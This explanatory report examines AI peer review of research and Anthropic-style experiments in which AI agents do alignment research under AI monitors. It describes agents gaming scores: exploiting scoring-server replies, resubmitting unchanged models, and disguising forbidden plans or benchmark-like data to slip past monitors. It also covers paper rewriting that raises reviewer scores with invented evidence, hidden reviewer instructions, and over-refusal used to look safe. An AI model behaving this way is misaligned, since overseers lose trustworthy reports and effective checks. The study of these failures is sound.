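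The organisers also tested whether reviewers under Policy A followed it. They put a hidden watermark in the PDFs that revealed when someone had given the file to a language model. It flagged about 800 reviews, roughly 1% of the total, and people checked each one. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because 398 reviewers with papers of their own had broken the rules. They counted 506 offenders in total, including reviewers without papers.

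These numbers are a minimum because the watermark detects only reviewers who upload the original file. *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man* predicts that reviewers will check for watermarks next time, and argues that the exercise treats a symptom of a reviewing system that no longer works. The 1% at ICML can't be compared with the 21% at ICLR to show that a ban reduces AI use, because the two conferences had different rules and very different detection methods.

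A laboratory could easily have the same problem without knowing it. Suppose it requires both a human expert and an automated reviewer to approve each safety result, so that one might catch what the other misses. If the expert is short of time and gives the report to the same language model, both approvals rest on that model's judgment. Even an expert who reviews the report honestly could lose much of their independence by reading the model's criticisms before forming their own view.

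### The Alignment Journal

The managing editors of the Alignment Journal, a new venue for alignment research, plan to let reviewers use AI, because they consider a ban unenforceable and think reviewers should use whatever helps them. The journal would also commission a report from a specialised AI reviewing service, but show it to reviewers only after they had submitted their own first report. The editors accept that this may waste some time if the AI raises something reviewers would have wanted to address from the start, but they prefer that to having everyone anchor on a single report. This order also leaves a record of what the person and the AI each found separately, which editors could use to learn what each tends to miss.

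People make the decisions at the Alignment Journal. A senior editor usually recruits another researcher to lead a paper's review, in a role like an area chair's. *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope* lists correctness first among three criteria for acceptance. The other two are insight and value to other researchers. The journal also requires authors to state serious caveats prominently, for example in the abstract.

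Reviewers are paid, unlike those at the large conferences. In an early plan, the editors suggested $500 to $2,000 per review, depending on the paper's length and the review's quality and speed, and about $3,000 per paper in total. For each accepted paper, a reviewer also writes a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and caveats, so readers can see the reviewers' doubts as well as their decision.

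The editors think language models are good at finding specific mistakes but weaker on questions that require understanding a long paper as a whole. They therefore plan to start by having AI look for errors that an editor can confirm from a paragraph or two, such as a mathematical mistake or an unreliable inference. At first, the system would only inform the editor. If it proved accurate, the journal might automatically return flagged papers to their authors, who could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems.

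Their other reasons are specific to the field. Alignment research draws on subjects from machine learning to philosophy and has few settled methods, so checks designed for clinical trials or standard benchmarks wouldn't transfer well. The journal also expects few submissions at first, which makes it possible to audit the AI's work by hand but leaves too little data to measure small improvements.

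MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that *The Alignment Journal* was open for submissions. The journal's homepage lists four papers under review, one of which is about when people can rely on a panel of AI reviewers that may themselves be misaligned. It is too early to say whether the journal's process catches more errors than a conference's does.

Even if it does, the journal will cover only part of the research that matters for a safety assessment. It is meant for claims that would remain significant without any particular model or dataset. It accepts rigorous empirical studies of misalignment, but rejects evaluations of a model's capabilities or tendencies that come without a theoretical or conceptual advance. An ordinary honesty test of a new model would probably fall outside its scope, although a developer might rely on such a test when deciding whether to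 deploy the model.

Paying for this kind of review on a larger scale may be easier than finding the reviewers. A laboratory whose agents produced 1,000 studies a week would pay about $3 million a week at the journal's suggested rate, which a large AI developer could afford. But with two or three reviewers per study, it would need 2,000 to 3,000 expert reviews a week. The journal's homepage lists four papers under review, which need nine reviewers in total and have three so far.

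## Repeatability, shared mistakes and gaming

A laboratory that can't find thousands of expert reviewers a week may be tempted to have an automated reviewer score studies instead. The scores are useful only if repeating a review gives about the same result, a second automated reviewer can catch what the first missed, and authors can't raise their scores without improving the research.

### Repeating the same review

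In a study published in October 2026, Zongrui Yang and colleagues at the University of Auckland had language models each review 200 ICLR papers ten times under identical conditions. Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, reports that this produced nearly 14,000 reviews. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did so for just over 30%.

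The differences were mostly small, with all ten scores within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. Ten identical scores is also a demanding standard. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time would give it ten times in a row for only about 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰ ≈ 0.57). Two people reviewing the same paper often differ by more than one point, so Voss is too harsh in treating a one-point shift between runs as a basic failure. Such a shift does matter for papers near a cutoff, where the verdict can depend on which run the laboratory used.

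Some models' review scores vary more than others'. *Style over Substance?* ran ten reviews of each of ten papers and found that the standard deviation of the scores was about half a point for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 1.24 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Small inconsistencies matter more when a verdict depends on many separate judgements. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), AI judges grade AI agents' research on open scientific problems, and a submission passes only if it meets every relevant item on a list. A different answer on one item can change the verdict. If 20 items were relevant, a judge that repeated its answer on each one 99% of the time would repeat all 20 answers only 82% of the time. A safety assessment that depends on many separate checks would have the same problem.

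A laboratory that checks only average results can miss this instability. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026), in *Review Arcade*, had six models review 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. Four of the models reviewed every paper three times. Their overall agreement with human scores barely changed from run to run. But the three scores were not all the same for 40.5% of papers, and they differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale for 22.1%.

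Averaging several runs reduces this noise, but it can't correct a reviewer that is consistently too lenient. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) tested averaging with GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model. With a fixed cutoff of 6, the model's agreement with the real decisions stayed at about 0.05 however many runs were averaged, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Moving the cutoff until the model rejected the right share of papers raised agreement to 0.29 with a single run.

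A reviewer can also be repeatable because it gives nearly every paper the same rating. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) tested twenty recent models on ICLR 2027 submissions, using the conference's 1 to 4 rating scale. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each rated 23 of the 24 papers in the main sample a 2. They also gave a 1 or 2 in 34 of their 40 reviews of papers that had won awards at major conferences. Both models distinguished papers better when asked for a paper's percentile among all submissions. On ICLR 2026 papers with known decisions, their ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance (AUC about 0.5), while their percentiles reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72.

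### Changing the model

Switching to a different model usually changes the scores far more than rerunning the same one. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. Their average ratings ranged from 3.95, near borderline reject, to 8.43, close to accept. Two reviews of the same paper by the same reviewer differed by less than one point on average.

Even an update within one product line can change how many papers a model accepts. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found that Claude Opus 4.6 would have accepted 62%, but Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, only 10%. All 95 changed verdicts went from accept to reject. On 60 papers, the share accepted fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Rerunning any of the four models changed its verdict on at most five of 24 papers.

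Telling the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted didn't bring their own acceptance rates close to that figure. With this information, Opus 4.6 accepted 92% of papers in the main sample and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%.

Guo also looked for the cause by removing the scores from both Opus versions' reviews and having each version rate the remaining text. Swapping in the newer version's criticisms alone lowered the share of acceptances by 35 percentage points. The newer version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, against 12 for the older one. GPT-6.1 Sol checked a sample of the criticisms against the papers and judged that 83% of the newer version's were supported, against 87% of the older one's. The newer version therefore seems mostly to report more real faults, but this doesn't settle whether those faults justify rejection.

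The two versions' rankings are more stable. Their percentiles correlated at 0.73 on 57 papers. When each version selected its own top 30%, the two made the same decision on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their raw ratings. Each version selected 17 papers, but only about 12 of these were the same.

A conference can work with rankings because it has a rough number of places to fill. A laboratory checking safety research usually can't, because the best of a hundred studies may still be wrong. It needs to judge each study against a fixed standard, but when a provider updates the model, absolute scores change more than rankings do.

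### Mistakes that AI reviewers share

Several reviewers are better than one only if they miss different things. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, which Baumann, Pei and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, argues that AI reviewers are too alike for using several of them to work well.

To measure how alike two reviews are, the team converted each one into an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model computes so that texts with similar content and wording get similar lists. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in exactly the same direction. One measure averages this over every pair of reviews of the same paper, so four reviews give six pairs. The other compares reviews of different papers, and shows how generic a reviewer's comments are. These are the results for 60 ICLR 2026 papers:

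| | Human reviewers | AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Same paper, whole review | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Same paper, weaknesses and questions only | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Different papers, whole review | 0.47 | 0.55 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), 0.65 (GPT-5.1) |

The second row is the most informative, because any two reviews of the same paper will summarise it in similar terms, and the gap widens when the summaries are removed. Some of the AI reviewers' questions would fit almost any paper. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while no five-word phrase appeared in even 1% of a sample of human reviews.

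The AI reviewers in this experiment all had the same instructions and the same long format, which would make their reviews more alike. The gap was much smaller among the real ICLR 2026 reviews, where people presumably used many different prompts. Reviews that a detector classed as AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Comparing only reviews of similar length roughly halved this difference. Embeddings also reflect subject and wording, so two reviews can score as similar even if one describes an experiment as convincing and the other describes it as flawed.

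Scores provide more direct evidence of shared judgement. On the 60 papers, GPT-5.1's scores correlated with Claude's at 0.49, but AI scores correlated with human scores at 0.15. Human reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.14 on these papers and 0.18 across the whole conference, so an AI reviewer agreed with a given human reviewer about as well as another human did.

The two models' scores had an unusually high correlation with each other, at 0.49. GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.26 with human scores, and Claude's at 0.12. If the models agreed only because their scores reflect the same quality that human reviewers notice, their scores should correlate at about 0.2 (0.26 × 0.12 ÷ 0.14). The rest of the correlation would come from something that affects both models' scores but not people's. The scores alone can't show whether that is a shared bias or real merit that people overlook.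 All of these figures are rough because they come from only 60 papers.

Baumann and colleagues think this uniformity explains why AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions less well than the human scores, which ICLR had used in making those decisions (AUC 0.71 against 0.82). But the gap is smaller (0.75 against 0.80) on the 1,850 papers with at least two AI reviews and two human reviews.

A study by Yuxiang Wei and colleagues is better evidence of shared blind spots, because its eight models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports the results, which cover 1,404 conference submissions. All eight reviews together missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. If the models' misses were independent, each model would have to miss at least 87% of the weaknesses to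 leave that many (0.87⁸ ≈ 0.33). In *Review Arcade*, GPT-5.4 alone mentioned about half of the weaknesses people raised. The two studies used different papers and different automated judges, but the comparison suggests that the models' misses overlap heavily. Some of the missed weaknesses may have been matters of taste or mistakes by the human reviewers.

The overlap limits what a larger panel can achieve. Suppose five automated reviewers each miss 36% of serious flaws, the rate at which AAAI's system missed planted errors. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same flaw only 0.6% of the time (0.36⁵). But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all five miss every flaw in it, which is 18% of all serious flaws. Each reviewer misses about 22% of the remaining flaws, and all five almost never miss the same one.

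| Number of reviewers | All miss the flaw, independent misses | All miss the flaw, half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 13% | 22% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 18.9% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 18.0% |

Out of 1,000 flawed studies, the independent panel would let 6 through and the other panel would let through 180. Adding reviewers beyond the third has almost no effect. The one-half figure is an assumption, and nobody has measured it for alignment research. But Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers repeat one another more than people do, so full independence is unrealistic.

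Letting AI reviewers confer may not help. In the study by Wei and colleagues, models that read each other's reviews moved their ratings closer together, but no closer to the human ratings. The team also had nine models act as area chair. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when working from AI reviews, and on 5.8% when working from human reviews. Some of that difference is expected, because the conference based its decisions on the human reviews. But a laboratory that treated a unanimous AI panel as almost certainly right would sometimes be badly wrong.

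### Raising the score by rewriting the paper

Some authors have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which most conferences forbid. Baumann and colleagues tested a less blatant approach they call paper laundering. They gave a language model a paper and an AI review of it, and had the model rewrite the paper to get a higher score. Rewriting cost about $0.25 per paper, and nobody ran new experiments or checked the result. Across 60 papers and 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting model and reviewing model, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale.

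The changes were mostly stylistic. The rewrites added 78% more hedging words, such as "may", than they removed, and 45% more words of emphasis, such as "robust". But when the team read five of the papers that had gained at least a point, they also found an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures and a new theorem with no proof. Some of the gain may therefore have come from false evidence, which would be worse for safety research than a gain from confident prose.

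Hatzel and colleagues separated these possibilities more carefully. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, for up to ten rounds. In one version, the model could make only superficial edits. In another, it could do anything that might help, including inventing evidence. In a third, it was neither forbidden nor encouraged to make deeper changes. For comparison, the team had the model score the unedited papers repeatedly.

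| | Score rose | Unchanged | Score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Superficial edits only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Deeper edits neither forbidden nor encouraged | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Any edits, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after superficial edits, but this overstates the effect of the edits, because 27% rose with no edits. Superficial edits still raised clearly more scores than they lowered, and the superficially edited version was the only one with a significant gain across all papers. The effect was larger on rejected papers, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

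Hatzel and colleagues suggest that permission to cheat didn't help more because the new material made the papers inconsistent, which the reviewer then penalised, or because the model's safeguards limited its cheating. The model rarely invented results outright. An agent trained to get papers accepted might cheat more.

The third version closely followed Baumann and colleagues' procedure but left out the instructions that could lead to new content, and its gain was not significant. This suggests that added content produced part of their gain of 0.45, although the two teams also used different models. Neither team had human reviewers score the edited papers, and some rewrites may have deserved the higher score because they made the paper clearer.

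Guo deleted the passages admitting limitations or negative results from 21 papers, and compared the effect with deleting background text of the same length. The papers' percentiles fell slightly, by 1.1 points with the GPT models and 1.4 with Claude Opus 5.5, but neither change was statistically significant. Reassuringly, this suggests an agent seeking a higher score from these reviewers would gain little by hiding its caveats. That may not hold for a caveat serious enough to invalidate the whole study.

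### What happens when an agent optimises against the reviewer

A rewrite that gains half a point matters mainly for borderline papers. The danger is greater when a laboratory uses the score to select or train its research agents. Hatzel and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. A simple way to see why is to split the score into parts:

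score = merit of the research + features the reviewer likes regardless of merit + chance

A higher score is some evidence of merit when authors write without the reviewer in mind. But an agent that writes many drafts and keeps the one with the highest score selects for all three parts of the score at once, and merit is usually the hardest to increase.

Chance alone can raise a paper's score by a large amount. Suppose repeated scores have a standard deviation of half a point, as they did for the steadier models in *Style over Substance?*. An agent that writes ten equally good drafts and keeps the one with the highest score will report a score about 0.8 points above the drafts' average. With 100 drafts, the gain is about 1.25 points. Scoring the chosen draft again and using only the new score removes this gain, and it takes just one extra review.

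Repeated submission has a similar effect on verdicts. Suppose half of an agent's studies are sound, and the reviewer accepts 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones. An accepted study is then 80% likely to be sound. If the agent can reword and resubmit each rejected study up to four times, with the same chances each time, nearly all the sound studies eventually pass, but so do 67% of the unsound ones (1 − 0.8⁵). An accepted study is then only 60% likely to be sound.

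An agent can't get a flawed study accepted by resubmitting it if the reviewer reliably catches the flaw. But if the reviewer always misses the flaw, scoring the winning submission again won't expose it, and training the agent on the reviewer's scores makes the problem worse. Suppose the reviewer never notices when a study uses the same monitor both to train a model not to deceive and to test whether it still does. Such studies tend to report impressive results, and they pass as easily as sound ones. Developers who reward the agent for high scores will get more of them, even if nobody intends it. The false acceptance rate measured before training will then understate the true rate, because a larger share of the agent's errors will be ones the reviewer misses. A panel of reviewers gives little protection if they all miss the same flaw, because they will all reward it.

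### Whether human review is any better

Human review is noisy too. King and Worthington list its documented faults, including low agreement between reviewers, bias based on who the authors are, and failure to detect major errors. Across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions, Guo found that one reviewer's rating correlated at only 0.20 with the average of the other two. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human. That difference is just short of statistical significance, but it gives no reason to think that a single human reviewer is more consistent than the model. People probably respond to polished writing as well, and neither rewriting experiment tested whether the edits would mislead human reviewers.

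Baumann and colleagues reply that human reviewers are many and have different expertise, so their errors partly cancel out, and a trick that works on one person may fail on the next. A single AI reviewer used for every paper has the same weakness every time. This is a good argument that a single AI reviewer is easier to game, especially since an agent can try thousands of drafts on an automated reviewer but not on a human expert. The argument is less convincing about blind spots, because people share those too. In Shah's experiment, almost every human reviewer let the planted error through.

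Baumann and colleagues want conferences to try to game an automated reviewer before using it, and to publish its instructions and model version so that outsiders can audit it. Guo recommends fixing the model version and rechecking any cutoff against human decisions whenever the version changes. A laboratory could do all of this, though it would have a reason to show the instructions only to auditors, since an agent that could read them could tailor its work to them.

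Better models won't necessarily solve the problem, because the agent that writes the papers can improve too. In the laundering experiment, the newer GPT-5.4 was a more effective rewriter than GPT-5.1 against all three reviewing models. A reviewer that resists today's rewrites would therefore need retesting with each new research agent, and after any training that rewards the agent for winning the reviewer's approval.

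## Experiments in which AI does alignment research and AI checks it

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two studies in which AI agents did alignment research and other AI systems did some or most of the checking. The agents worked on problems with a computed score, so the automated reviewers had less to judge than they would in most alignment research. The earlier study had few safeguards, and the agents found several ways to cheat. The later study added AI monitors to catch cheating.

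### Nine agents on weak-to-strong generalisation

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The agents' score was the performance gap recovered (PGR), where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. The agents mostly worked on one task, predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared findings and code. The researchers kept the correct answers on a separate server, which returned a PGR each time an agent submitted predictions.

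Two of the authors first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Computing and model use cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

This comparison favours the agents. At eight hours a day, two people would have worked about 112 hours, and they only tuned existing methods. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, which let them adjust their methods to the test, so the 0.97 is probably higher than the same method would score on new questions.

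Wen and colleagues therefore tried the agents' two best methods on tasks that the agents hadn't used in their search. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on checking answers to maths problems and 0.47 on checking computer code, which was still twice the human result. The other method scored 0.75 on maths but made performance on code worse. So at least one of the methods works beyond the original task, though how well depends on the new task.

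A trial on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced an improvement of only half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' most effective, but the full write-up gives its PGR as 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method with a PGR of 0.97 would work on a commercial model.

### How the agents cheated, and why a different test set missed it

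The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it could ignore the weak teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others kept whichever result came from a lucky random seed, or used the scoring server's replies to work out some of the hidden answers. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries.

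Limiting the number of submissions didn't help much either. Cheating stopped only at very strict limits, such as ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still cheated in the same ways.

The maths and coding shortcuts are the most worrying for automated review, because they also passed a standard test for shortcuts. Researchers often test a method on questions from a different source, because a trick specific to the original questions should fail there. Here both sets of questions contained the same patterns, so the shortcuts scored well on both. A reviewer that saw only the scores would have had good reason to believe the methods worked, and someone had to look at what the methods did to find the shortcuts.

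For now, people can still understand and check the agents' solutions. Wen and colleagues spent far less time doing this than they would have spent inventing the solutions themselves. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for scores, since nothing would then keep the methods understandable. Anthropic concludes that people will need to inspect both the results and the methods of automated researchers.

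### Ten alignment failures and a chain of automated checks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, put many more checks in the agents' way. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure. These include deception (saying something the model knows to be false when under pressure), sycophancy, and obeying instructions hidden in a document, known as prompt injection. For each failure they picked a small, freely downloadable model that was prone to it, and had agents look for a training method that would fix it:

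1. Four AI agents survey earlier research and write a shared guide to existing methods.
2. Five automated alignment researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each receives a definition of the failure, the names of the benchmarks and a set of rules, but no test questions.
3. An agent chooses a method and writes a short paper explaining the idea, the training data and the earlier work behind it. The system freezes the paper before any results exist, so the agent can't later change its explanation to fit them.
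4. A monitor, also running on Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code. It rejects the method if the code uses benchmark data or relies on the agent or a larger model to write training examples.
5. Another AI monitor compares the paper with the code, and rejects the method if they differ in substance or the paper omits something a reader would need to reproduce it.
6. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and sends it to a separate evaluator for scoring.
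7. The system posts the score on a leaderboard and a forum that all five agents can read, and the agent starts on its next idea.

The monitors' task was easier than a conference reviewer's. The short papers contain no results, so a monitor does not have to judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion, which automated reviewers failed to do in Dycke and Gurevych's test. It only has to check whether the code breaks a rule or differs from its description. The benchmarks measure whether the method worked, and people checked each benchmark by hand before using it, reading about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses.

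### How the agents' methods are scored

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the distance to a perfect score the training has covered:

gap closed = (score after training − score before training) ÷ (perfect score − score before training)

On one benchmark for hallucination, for example, the untrained model stuck to its source document in 57.7% of its answers. A method that raised this to 78.9% would close half of the gap to 100% (21.2 ÷ 42.3), halving the number of unfaithful answers.

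Each failure has three to five benchmarks, and the agents try to raise the geometric mean of the gaps closed. With three benchmarks, that means multiplying the three fractions and taking the cube root. The best method against sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another. Its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third:

∛(0.68 × 0.33 × 0.08) ≈ 0.26

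An ordinary average would have been 36%. The geometric mean gives more weight to the weakest result, and a method scores zero if there is even one benchmark it doesn't improve. This makes it hard to win by exploiting a quirk of a single benchmark.

That precaution mattered. When Chen and colleagues had a team work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the method closed 2% and −12% of the gap, the negative figure meaning that it made the model worse. A laboratory that tested only on the first benchmark would have accepted a method that hardly worked on the other two.

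The evaluator also tests the model's knowledge, maths and instruction following, and rejects methods that damage these general abilities too much. This check is loose, because drops of less than about 11 to 13 points can pass. All ten winning methods lowered the model's instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues accept that the check can rule out a collapse in the model's abilities but can't show that they are unchanged.

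### Results, and the comparison with human researchers

The agents improved the scores on all ten failures. The first version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the size of the gains. For seven of the failures, there are also ideas from human researchers to compare them with:

| Failure | Gap closed by best AI method | Gap closed by best human idea |
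|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | 82% | 51% |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 2% |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 10% |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | 57% | no ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 0% |
| Hallucination | 40% | no ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | no ideas |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% |

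The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, all of whom had published on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues then turned the ideas into code and scored them as they had scored the agents' methods. An idea that failed the check on general abilities scored zero, even if it made the model safer. One human idea against deception closed 68% of the gap but failed that check.

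On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the people had to submit a written plan without testing it, while each team of agents scored about 150 methods and could learn from every result. Training methods often need several attempts before they work, so this mostly compares searching with guessing once. Chen and colleagues also say it isn't a direct comparison.

The extra attempts may have contributed much to the deception results. The best human idea and the best AI method both train the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a plain question. The AI version mainly adds refinements, such as pairs of examples that differ only in that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. A person with the same leaderboard and computing power might have found similar improvements.

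The agents were cheap. Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour, so one idea could cost up to $1,200. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model use, or at most $960 for a team of five working for 48 hours. The agent figures leave out the graphics processors and the time people spent choosing and checking the benchmarks. The $22 an hour in the weak-to-strong study, by contrast, includes computing.

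Human ideas didn't help the agents much either. The 30 runs in which a team started from a human proposal did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents tended to settle on one approach anyway. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The study's 1,601 methods therefore represent far fewer independent ideas, and if a popular approach has a hidden flaw, many of the methods will share it.

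### Do the gains hold outside the benchmarks?

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on this hidden test for all ten failures. But some of the hidden tests were closely related to the visible ones. For power seeking, the hidden test used different games from the same collection of text adventures.

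From the leading methods for each failure, they then picked the one with the best held-out score and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where it still worked. They also ran behavioural audits with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents a situation that might provoke the failure and holds a conversation with the model. Another AI rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and length of conversation.

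The audits matter because nobody used them to choose these methods. The benchmark scores are biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues point out, because each winner has the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points (one standard deviation), the winner would still appear about eight points better than it was. Real methods differ in quality, so the bias should be smaller. It can't explain the 31-point lead on deception, but it could account for some of the 14-point lead on sycophancy.

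For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard. These are the average ratings, where lower is safer:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winning method did no better in the audit than a method from the middle of the leaderboard. The method at the bottom improved the benchmark scores slightly but left the model more deceptive than before. On prompt injection, nearly all of the improvement came in the lower half of the leaderboard.

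The cause isn't clear. The benchmarks may stop measuring anything that matters to the audit beyond a certain score, or the small models may already be as safe as half an hour of training can make them. The audit covered only four methods per failure, so it could also have missed a small benefit from scoring higher. In any case, a laboratory shouldn't assume that the top method is safer than one some way below it.

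### Choosing methods that an AI judge considers novel

Conference reviewers reward novelty, so it matters whether an automated reviewer's novelty ratings predict safety. Chen and colleagues reran the search on sycophancy and power seeking with one added rule. The agents could train a model only after Claude Sonnet 5 had searched the literature and rated their idea above 60 out of 100 for how surprising it was.

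The winning methods became more novel, according to AI judges. Their novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while human ideas for the same failures scored 36 and 41. On the benchmarks, the novel method beat the original winner on sycophancy and matched it on power seeking.

In the audits, the novel method was much safer than the original winner on power seeking, but on sycophancy it was worse than the original and barely better than no training. An automated reviewer that judged by benchmark scores and novelty would therefore have preferred the wrong method for sycophancy. There was only one run for each failure, so these results can't show whether selecting for novelty helps or hurts on average.

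### A weaker model trains a stronger one

The plan for automating alignment research depends on agents being able to align more capable successors. Chen and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 is only slightly weaker, scoring 156 against 158 on an index that combines many capability benchmarks. The early Opus had already received some alignment-related training, but not most of what Anthropic gives its released models.

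Over about 60 hours, the agent tried more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, which had only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit covering all ten failures. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

That is an impressive result for so little data, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The agent used this audit to choose between its attempts, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the measure it was trying to raise. Anthropic's training had to prepare the model for everything its users might ask, including situations the audit doesn't cover. Chen and colleagues say the finding doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

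Experiments on two other large models show what can happen when an audit score is the target. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring attempt reached 48 points, but the system rejected it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. The best accepted attempt scored 22. The same problem was involved in 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. Refusing more is an easy way to look safe, and the researchers had added a check for it in advance, but they couldn't have added one for a shortcut they hadn't thought of.

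### How much the cheating figures show

After each run, an automated monitor searched the agents' records, including their written reasoning, for cheating. Claude Sonnet 5 read each record in pieces and rated how suspicious each piece was from 1 to 5. If any piece scored 4 or more, Claude Opus 4.8 read the whole record and decided whether the agent had cheated. The monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), and none of the flagged methods became a reported result.

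The attempts were of three kinds, and some belonged to more than one:

- resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score (26 cases)
- making training data that resembled a benchmark while trying to keep the monitor from noticing (10)
- disguising a forbidden plan so that the automated reviewer would approve it (8)

Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. Resubmitting a model exploits the same noise that inflates the winners' scores, but the agent does it deliberately and with one method instead of 150.

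The attempts to mislead the reviewer are rarer but more important. In these, the agent worked out what the reviewer would object to and planned its description accordingly, even though nobody had trained it to win this reviewer's approval. Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent could manipulate the evaluation or cherry-pick results.

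The low rate of cheating is less reassuring than it looks, because the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the final judge of suspicious records all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 doesn't classify some trick as cheating, the agents may use it, the monitor may approve it and the judge may clear it. Claude Sonnet 5 provides a partly separate check, but it comes from the same developer, and Opus 4.8 can overrule its flags.

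Nor does the study measure how many cases the monitor missed. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested this skill on 169 records of AI agents doing machine-learning research, all of which contained known cheating. One of the tasks came from the weak-to-strong study. A typical record had more than a million characters and 264 commands, of which only one was part of the cheating. The monitors had to identify the exact commands:

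| Monitor | Share of cheating commands found | Share of flagged commands that were cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 73% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55% | 59% |

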